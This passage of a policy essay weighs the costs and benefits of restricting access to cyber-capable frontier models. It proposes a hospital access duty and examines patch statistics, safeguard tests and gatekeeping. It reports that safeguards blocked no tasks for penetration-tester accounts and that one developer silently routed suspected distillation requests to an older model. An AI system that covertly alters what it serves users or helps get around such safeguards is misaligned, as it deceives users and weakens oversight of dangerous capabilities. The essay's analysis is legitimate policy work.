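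The courts ruled on what the government may do to a developer that refuses to supply a model, but neither decided whether it can compel the developer to supply one. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the government on the grounds that the military can't safely depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful operations. That is a good reason to settle the terms before relying on a model, and to buy another if the talks fail. It is a weaker reason for compulsion, because Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The government would have a better case if only one model could do an urgent and necessary job.

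The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

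The memorandum binds agencies as buyers, so a developer that doesn't sell to them owes them nothing under it. A developer can always switch off a model that runs on its own computers, so agencies that take the policy literally will want copies on systems they control. Each additional copy has to be guarded. An intelligence agency may be able to do that well, but a hospital that demanded the same independence probably could not.

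### Hospitals, allies and evaluators

A provision meant to help small defenders has much less force. In Executive Order 14409, the White House gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives and guidance on access to security tools for critical infrastructure, naming rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". Community banks welcomed this, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. The headline overstates the order, which directs the department to help but puts no duty on developers, and a bank could not sue to enforce it.

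The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear how the government would pay for the wider services. The department may have the most influence through another part of the order, under which the government works with developers to choose their early partners. The department could propose a security company that serves 200 rural hospitals, which would help more of them than proposing hospitals one at a time.

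Foreign users have even less to rely on. Mondaq reports that Legion, a legal technology company, sued over the June export order because its Canadian teams had lost access. Other foreign users never had access. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes officials in allied capitals looking through the first list of Mythos partners and finding a limited selection of American corporations. RUSI expects exclusion to push countries towards using open-weight models or building their own, and cites a British plan for a "fully sovereign" model backed by companies such as BAE Systems.

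Britain could require an American developer to serve British hospitals as a condition of doing business in the country. But if the US government forbade the export, the developer would have to break one country's law. A dependable right of access would need an agreement between the two governments, perhaps a standing exemption for named hospitals and their security firms.

Leicht suggests that allies bargain for access instead. They would offer cheap energy to American data centres in return for a contractual promise of the newest models, and a company that broke the promise could lose power to its data centre. This could work well against a company that prefers other customers, but less well against an export order, which takes effect whatever the contract says. Leicht expects the companies to lobby against such an order. He also accepts that allies would have to secure their data centres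 better.

Evaluators need to test a model for a few weeks, with its refusals turned off and perhaps with some view of its internal reasoning. The EU's AI Office can require developers to give access and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. But the EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to be open with the AI Office because it regulates them. In the United States, agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let a federal standards institute test major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not cover every leading developer or require the results to be made public.

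The case for requiring a developer to give access is stronger for evaluators than for most customers. A developer that picks its own evaluators can avoid the ones most likely to find something embarrassing. Evaluators' access is also brief, involves few people, and can take place on the developer's own computers.

### A duty to serve the hospital

A workable law could start with a narrow rule. If a developer supplies a dangerous capability to any outside organisation, or sells a product built on it, it must also offer hosted access to qualifying operators of essential services. It would not have to share a model it has judged too dangerous for anyone outside to use. A developer could therefore avoid the duty by giving no outsiders access, but it would lose the income and early repairs that its chosen partners bring.

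To qualify, the hospital must run systems whose failure could endanger patients. It must have applied to the developer and been refused, or received no answer within ten working days. It must also show that neither the public version nor a good open-weight model can do the work. If two developers could both serve the hospital and each says the other should, the authority picks one.

The price of access is the cost of computing plus a share of the cost of development. If a full check of the hospital's software takes 500 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens, it would cost $6,000 at Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2. Suppose the computing costs the developer $2,400, and the developer spent $2 billion creating the model and expects to spend $5 billion on computing for all its customers. Spreading the development cost evenly over that computing adds 40%, or $960, so the hospital would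 pay $3,360.

These figures are invented, except for Anthropic's prices. An authority would need to audit the real figures, because a developer gains by overstating its costs, and decide how much failed research to count among those costs. A simple safeguard is to cap the price at what other vetted customers pay. On the same assumptions, the computing needed to check the software of all of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States once would cost $14.4 million. Leicht is right that computing is scarce and that each new user of a frontier model costs a good deal to serve, but the shortage would rarely justify refusing access for a job this limited.

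The hospital registers the systems it owns, follows the same account-security rules as other vetted users, and reports a lost security key within a day. If it can't meet these conditions, an approved security firm does the work for it. The developer can suspend the account immediately if it sees suspicious activity, but must give the authority its evidence within two working days.

**Disputes.** A public cybersecurity agency has 14 days to decide whether the hospital qualifies. A separate panel decides disputes about price, and access starts even if the price is still in dispute. Suppose the head start is 120 days and defenders again fix half the remaining flaws every 60 days. A hospital that waits 14 days for access can then fix 71% of its flaws before attackers catch up, compared with 50% if the decision takes 60 days.

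The developer's duty to give the hospital access should end when the hospital can get an equivalent service on the open market, when the hospital breaks the security conditions, or after a year unless the agency renews the duty. It should not end just because attackers get an equivalent model, since the hospital then needs access even more.

### Objections to the duty

Drug companies say that compulsory licences weaken the incentive to invest, and AI developers could say the same. Under this design, the developer gets $3,360 instead of $6,000, but it had already turned down the $6,000. It would lose money only if hospitals that now pay full price switched to the lower price, and requiring a prior refusal should mostly prevent that. A developer also can't easily stop creating the capability in response, since Mythos Preview's cyber skills came from general improvements that Anthropic wanted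 anyway. The objection would be much stronger if a legislature later extended the duty to every business with a security team or set a price below cost, and investors may fear from the start that this will happen.

More accounts also mean more ways for the capability to leak, and this objection is harder to answer. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year. With 200 accounts, the chance of at least one theft is about 18%. With 6,000 more, a theft is almost certain, and the developer should expect about six. If 20 security firms served all the hospitals instead, the chance would be about 20%. The true figure would be higher, because an account that reaches 300 hospitals is worth more effort to steal. But a thief would get only some hours of use against registered systems and would not get the model itself. If the developer had to provide weights, each theft would be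 a permanent loss, which is the main reason to require only hosted access.

The last objection is that the law could force a developer to help with something it thinks is wrong. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that this is a real concern. A duty to serve "all lawful uses" would let the user's own government decide what the developer must help with, because a government can change what is lawful. The hospital's right covers only the defence of its own systems, which few developers would object to on principle. A developer might still have a specific reason to distrust a hospital, such as evidence that its managers sell data, and it should be able to raise this with the agency. The law should also forbid the government to use the hospital's right for its own purposes, so that an intelligence service can't get the model by asking a public hospital to apply for it.

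## Measuring what restricted access achieves and costs

A duty to serve more hospitals is justified only if the extra users do more good than harm, and a developer that refuses to serve them needs evidence about the same balance. Judging either decision requires measuring how much harm the restriction prevents, how many flaws defenders fix before attackers find them, what excluded people lose, and how much power goes to whoever decides who gets access.

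| Quantity | Usable indicator | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Attacks that show signs of a capability as strong as the restricted one | An attack that never happened leaves no trace, and investigators often can't tell which tools an attacker used |
| Flaws fixed first | Flaws that users have patched before anyone exploits them | Developers usually count flaws found or patches written, and a patch protects nobody until users install it |
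| Benefits lost | Work that a random sample of refused applicants could not do by other means | Applicants may exaggerate, and the sample misses people who never applied |
| Power gained | Refusal rates, waiting times and prices for the developer's competitors, compared with its other customers | Competitors may differ in other ways, and the developer holds the records |

Developers publish far more about flaws than about anything else in this table.

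### What defenders found and fixed

A headline number of software flaws can refer to any of four successive stages: a model reports a possible flaw, a person confirms that it is real, someone discloses it to the software's maintainers, and the maintainers fix it.

| Work | Found | Confirmed | Disclosed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, April to July 2026 | No total given | At least 129,000 | Mostly the partners' own software | No total given |
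| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November | 37,966 | About 5,500 by early October | 5,087 | 629 |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | 81 new high-severity flaws | 81 | 81 | "Many" |
| GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel | 2,308 | 1,724 | 304 critical findings | No total given |

The developers reported all of these figures themselves. The 129,000 comes from a survey of only some of Anthropic's partners, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but that would be an overestimate if the partners with the most to report were the most likely to answer. More than 33,000 of the flaws that Anthropic and its partners verified have so far been rated high or critical.

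By May, Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had disclosed about 530 high or critical flaws by then, and maintainers had patched 75.

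According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May, and 97 had been patched. By 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

These counts allow a rough check of the earlier assumption that defenders fix half the remaining flaws every 60 days. Maintainers produced 532 known patches in the 164 days between the two dates. Even if all of them had gone to the 1,499 flaws waiting in May, they would have cleared only 35% of that backlog, a rate that halves it about every 260 days. At that rate, defenders would fix 27% of the flaws during a 120-day head start and 43% during a 210-day one, compared with 75% and 91% under the earlier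 assumption.

The real pace of patching may be faster, because Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch, it has since removed duplicates from its count, and maintainers may sensibly leave minor flaws for later. In May it reported that high- or critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, although that average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

VulnCheck, an outside company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, is much harsher. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, its public register of individual findings. VulnCheck compares this with all 37,966 findings and calls the result a "staggering failure". But most of those findings are guesses by the model that no person has reviewed, so nobody has had a chance to fix them.

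The 217 is probably too low as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists another 4,866 findings that the ledger shows as reported but not fixed. The two figures add up to 5,083, almost exactly the number on Anthropic's dashboard, so the two sources seem to cover the same flaws but label them differently, for reasons that aren't clear. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work. Even by Anthropic's count, seven of every eight disclosed flaws had no known patch.

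Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of the company's own findings, so the more than 1,600 duplicates that VulnCheck also cites aren't evidence that other people are finding the flaws first. VulnCheck's earlier analysis is better evidence because it found several patches older than Anthropic's reports. In one case, the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. The same dashboard page shows that Anthropic's "true positive rate", now 94.2%, counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, so it overstates how many reports are useful.

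OpenAI's Linux results show how much the restricted model helps anyone who has it, including an attacker. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 flaws it reproduced, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 with the same research tool, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. These exploits give anyone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was working on the rest, so it probably held exploits for hundreds of flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed.

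### What maintainers say

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, provides the best evidence for the restricted programmes. It fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead said OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber led to further high-severity discoveries and architectural improvements, according to Help Net Security. The model also showed that 30 known problems were worse than Mozilla had thought. Another 81 flaws turned up after several generations of leading models had already examined the code, so each stronger model can find more flaws even when defenders believe they are nearly finished.

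Results were very different for curl, a file-transfer tool with some 20 billion installations. In May, Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in it. The curl team accepted one, of low severity, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026). Of the other four, three were documented limitations and one was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, but said results might differ for other software.

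Anthropic later opened a scanning service to open-source projects that ask for it. In November it sent curl 45 reports at once, rating 44 low severity and one medium (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). By VulnCheck's count, curl had decided that 19 of the first 34 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Unusually thorough testing had already removed the easy flaws from curl, so a neglected project would probably get more from a scan, though it would have fewer people to sort the results.

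That sorting is now the main constraint. As of October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand and had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for everything. Some maintainers had earlier asked it to slow down. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which security engineers review findings before maintainers receive them, because finding flaws does not by itself protect users. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as writing on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true". Quick fixes also need checking, because AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

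None of these counts measures what defenders would have found if more of them had had access. The nearest comparison comes from Claude Security, which at first used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7. Its business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched from Anthropic's reports in seven months. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses being able to fix their own code without waiting for volunteers. The comparison suggests that access helps most when the person who finds a flaw can also repair it, but it is weak evidence of which model is better.

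A developer with 200 places and 400 equally suitable applicants could get better evidence by choosing among them at random. After 60 days, it could compare how many serious flaws had been fixed by the applicants who got access and by those who didn't. Patches to shared software would help both groups and hide part of the effect, so the comparison would work best for systems that only one organisation uses.

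### What attackers did over the same months

Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026, but nobody has shown how much of the increase came from AI. According to Google figures from October cited by ITPro, monthly vulnerability disclosures had more than doubled since the start of the year, and the number of exploited vulnerabilities had risen similarly. Attackers may have used AI to find flaws or to turn published patches into exploits. Defenders may also have become better at noticing attacks. Public catalogues can't settle this because they omit flaws that people have found but not disclosed, as Epoch AI notes of its own data.

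In at least one confirmed case, real attackers used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google identified the exploit, the first of its kind. HotHardware doesn't name the model, so it could be that somebody's restrictions failed or that the attackers didn't need a restricted model. OpenAI also says it is seeing more attempts at misuse, but outsiders can't check this against its logs.

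Only two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic are known to have been exploited, one in the publishing system Ghost and the other in the file server Rejetto HFS. VulnCheck takes this as evidence against the alarm over Mythos. It could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the programme's purpose. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to compare these flaws with similar ones that people found by other means and disclosed in the same months.

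Tests of the safeguards give more direct evidence, though they measure what the safeguards block rather than how much harm they prevent. Anthropic ran 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark on Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards stopped every task at the first prompt for ordinary users and 46 for customers in the defensive tier. They stopped none in the tier for penetration testers, where the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. An attacker would therefore gain a great deal from a penetration tester's account. The tests don't show how well the safeguards hold up against someone who spends weeks trying to get around them.

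Restricting customers also does not prevent a developer's own accidents. The July break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's test agents, so vetting customers could not have stopped it. A full account of harm has to include attacks that begin inside the companies that restrict access.

### What the gatekeepers gain

Security companies used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure. Axios argues that access to models now matters as well, which makes Anthropic and OpenAI a new centre of power in the industry. Selective access also lets them earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

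Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes widening access partly through the company's own scanner, Claude Security. A scanner is harder to misuse than an open prompt, but providing access this way also gives a small hospital a reason to buy Anthropic's product instead of a rival's. In the same announcement, Anthropic offers $35 million in Claude credits to people who defend open-source software. The credits are useful, but they can be spent only on Claude, and they cost Anthropic less than their face value.

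Restricting access to a model can keep its price up even when the developer charges no premium for restricted access. Many companies can host an open-weight model, and they compete on price, but only the developer and its partners can sell a restricted one. The simulated attack that cost about $85 with Claude in AISI's July tests cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's open model. Much of that difference comes from the models themselves, so it doesn't measure how restriction affects prices.

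Developers also restrict what customers may build. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms have long barred customers from using model output to train competing models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it went further and, without telling users, had an older model answer requests that looked like distillation. It did tell users when it diverted requests about cybersecurity or biology. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes anger among researchers, some of whom saw an attempt to hold back open-source AI. Anthropic apologised and made the diversion visible two days after the launch.

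Safety is a real reason to stop people from distilling a model's answers about exploits, but extending the ban to its translations or spreadsheet formulas mostly protects the developer's market.

Restricted access may delay security work at small projects. Anthropic's partners had promised curl early access to Mythos, but a month passed before someone who already had access ran the scan as a favour, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*. The delay did little harm because the scan found one minor flaw, but nobody could have known that beforehand. The Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy think tank, warns that countries which have seen Washington cut off Fable and Mythos may choose Chinese models instead. Any measure of lost benefits should therefore count defenders who stop applying for access as well as those a developer refuses.

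### Opening access or keeping it narrow

The Stimson Center argues for wider access partly because restrictions don't work for long. Open models trail closed ones by months, so time and money spent guarding today's model will soon lose their value. Spending them on faster patching and stronger systems would help against every later model too. The think tank notes that the Trump administration instead proposed cutting $700 million from the main civilian cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. It also argues that openness lets many more people inspect software and AI models for problems, and that gatekeeping sets a precedent that less scrupulous companies could exploit. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind.

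In his Transformer article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, makes a related argument against the government's June shutdown. By then, GPT-5.5 had finished one of AISI's attack simulations in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview, so a ban on Anthropic's models could not contain the capability. He thinks openness favours defenders, who are more numerous and better coordinated than attackers. More than 80 security leaders made a similar objection to the shutdown. He also complains that the government published no threshold, technical finding or way to contest the decision.

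Krikorian concedes that restriction can provide extra time. Mozilla received Mythos early as a selected user, so its 271 fixes are evidence that access can help a capable defender, but not that everyone should have it. Krikorian's argument is strongest against a shutdown that takes the tool away from both attackers and defenders.

The case for restricting access is that attackers can exploit a flaw after it is found but before the software's users are protected. Anthropic argued in May that models like Mythos make this much faster and cheaper, and that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A head start would let the makers of widely used software repair it first. The Linux results support the concern. An attacker with GPT-6 Cyber could have written exploits for several times as many flaws as with GPT-5.6 Sol, and there were far more flaws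 than disclosed fixes.

This argument depends on the restricted model being clearly better than what attackers already have. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to check this. Stenberg's experience with curl fits that view, but Mozilla's does not. Any advantage Mythos has probably depends on the software and on whether the task is finding flaws or exploiting them.

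Both sides agree that patching is the bottleneck, but this supports wider access in some cases and restriction in others. Thousands more people looking for flaws in software that volunteers maintain would mostly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws. A hospital that can repair its own systems, however, can start fixing each flaw the day it finds it. So the best candidates for wider access are organisations that control the code they want to check, along with the firms that maintain it for them.

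### A break-even calculation

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to admit 10,000 more users. Each would gain $5,000 from access, for a total of $50 million, and ten of them are malicious. The benefits of opening access exceed the expected losses unless each malicious user adds more than $5 million of expected loss. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a malicious user with a 1% chance of carrying out a $500 million attack would reach that limit.

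Now suppose a freely available model already gives malicious users 80% of the help they would get from the restricted one. If harm rises in proportion to help, someone who could do $25 million of damage with the restricted model could do $20 million without it, so access adds only $5 million. The restriction is therefore worthwhile only if each malicious user could do more than $25 million of damage in total.

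| Gain per user | Malicious users | Added loss each at break-even | Total harm each, if a free model gives 80% of the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 10 | $5 million | $25 million |
| $5,000 | 100 | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| $1,000 | 10 | $1 million | $5 million |
| $20,000 | 10 | $20 million | $100 million |

Defenders can download the free model too, so its help has to be subtracted from the benefits of access as well as from the harm. If the $5,000 is the whole value of AI help to a hospital, and a free model already provides 80% of it, access adds only $1,000 and the third row applies. The $25 million figure is right only if the $5,000 is what a hospital gains beyond the free model.

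The assumption that harm is proportional to help may also be wrong. An attacker who can do 80% of the steps may cause no damage if the missing 20% includes the step that makes the attack work. In AISI's December test, the two strongest models took over the hardened network in every completed run, while the previous generation never did.

A developer can also screen users instead of admitting or refusing everyone. Suppose a check stops nine of the ten malicious users and wrongly refuses 5% of the others. The developer then keeps about $47.5 million of the benefit and admits one malicious user. Dropping the check would add only about $2.5 million in benefits and let in nine more malicious users. Leaving aside the cost of the check itself, that would be worthwhile only if each of those nine added less than about $278,000 of expected loss. On these numbers, admitting many more users through a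 decent check is much easier to defend than admitting everyone or no one.

Nobody knows how many applicants are malicious or how much each would add to the expected loss. The loss is harder to estimate, because a single rare attack could outweigh years of small ones. Nobody has a reliable figure for the average user's gain either, though the proposed lottery could provide one. Developers could estimate the free model's share by giving it the same tasks as the restricted model, but would have to repeat the test whenever a better open model appeared.

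The calculation also combines gains and losses to different people. Users gain the $5,000, but patients suffer if the gang attacks a hospital. Even if the total gains from opening access exceed the losses, the developer may still owe those patients a reason for exposing them to the risk, or some means of compensation.

### Signs that safety has become exclusivity

Medicine shows that companies can use a genuine safety restriction to keep out competitors, as some drug makers did when they refused to sell samples to generic firms. The following signs should prompt an outside review of an AI developer's restriction, although each can have an innocent explanation:

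- The restriction continues after a freely available model can do the same work as cheaply, and the developer sets no date to reconsider it.
- The developer refuses a rival scanner company but admits customers with weaker security.
- Applicants get in faster if they buy the developer's other products.
- Vetted users pay more than the extra cost of vetting and monitoring them.
- The developer's own product uses the dangerous capability for customers who have not passed vetting, while outside products with the same limits cannot.
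- Bans on building other models cover harmless subjects, or the developer enforces them without telling the user.
- Access widens when a competitor launches a similar product, with no new evidence about the safeguards.

An auditor could test for favouritism by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant competes with the developer. Suppose the auditor submits 100 pairs, and the developer admits 80 of the non-competitors and 50 of the competitors. That gap would be far too large to attribute to chance, and the developer would have to show what danger the 30 extra refusals prevented.
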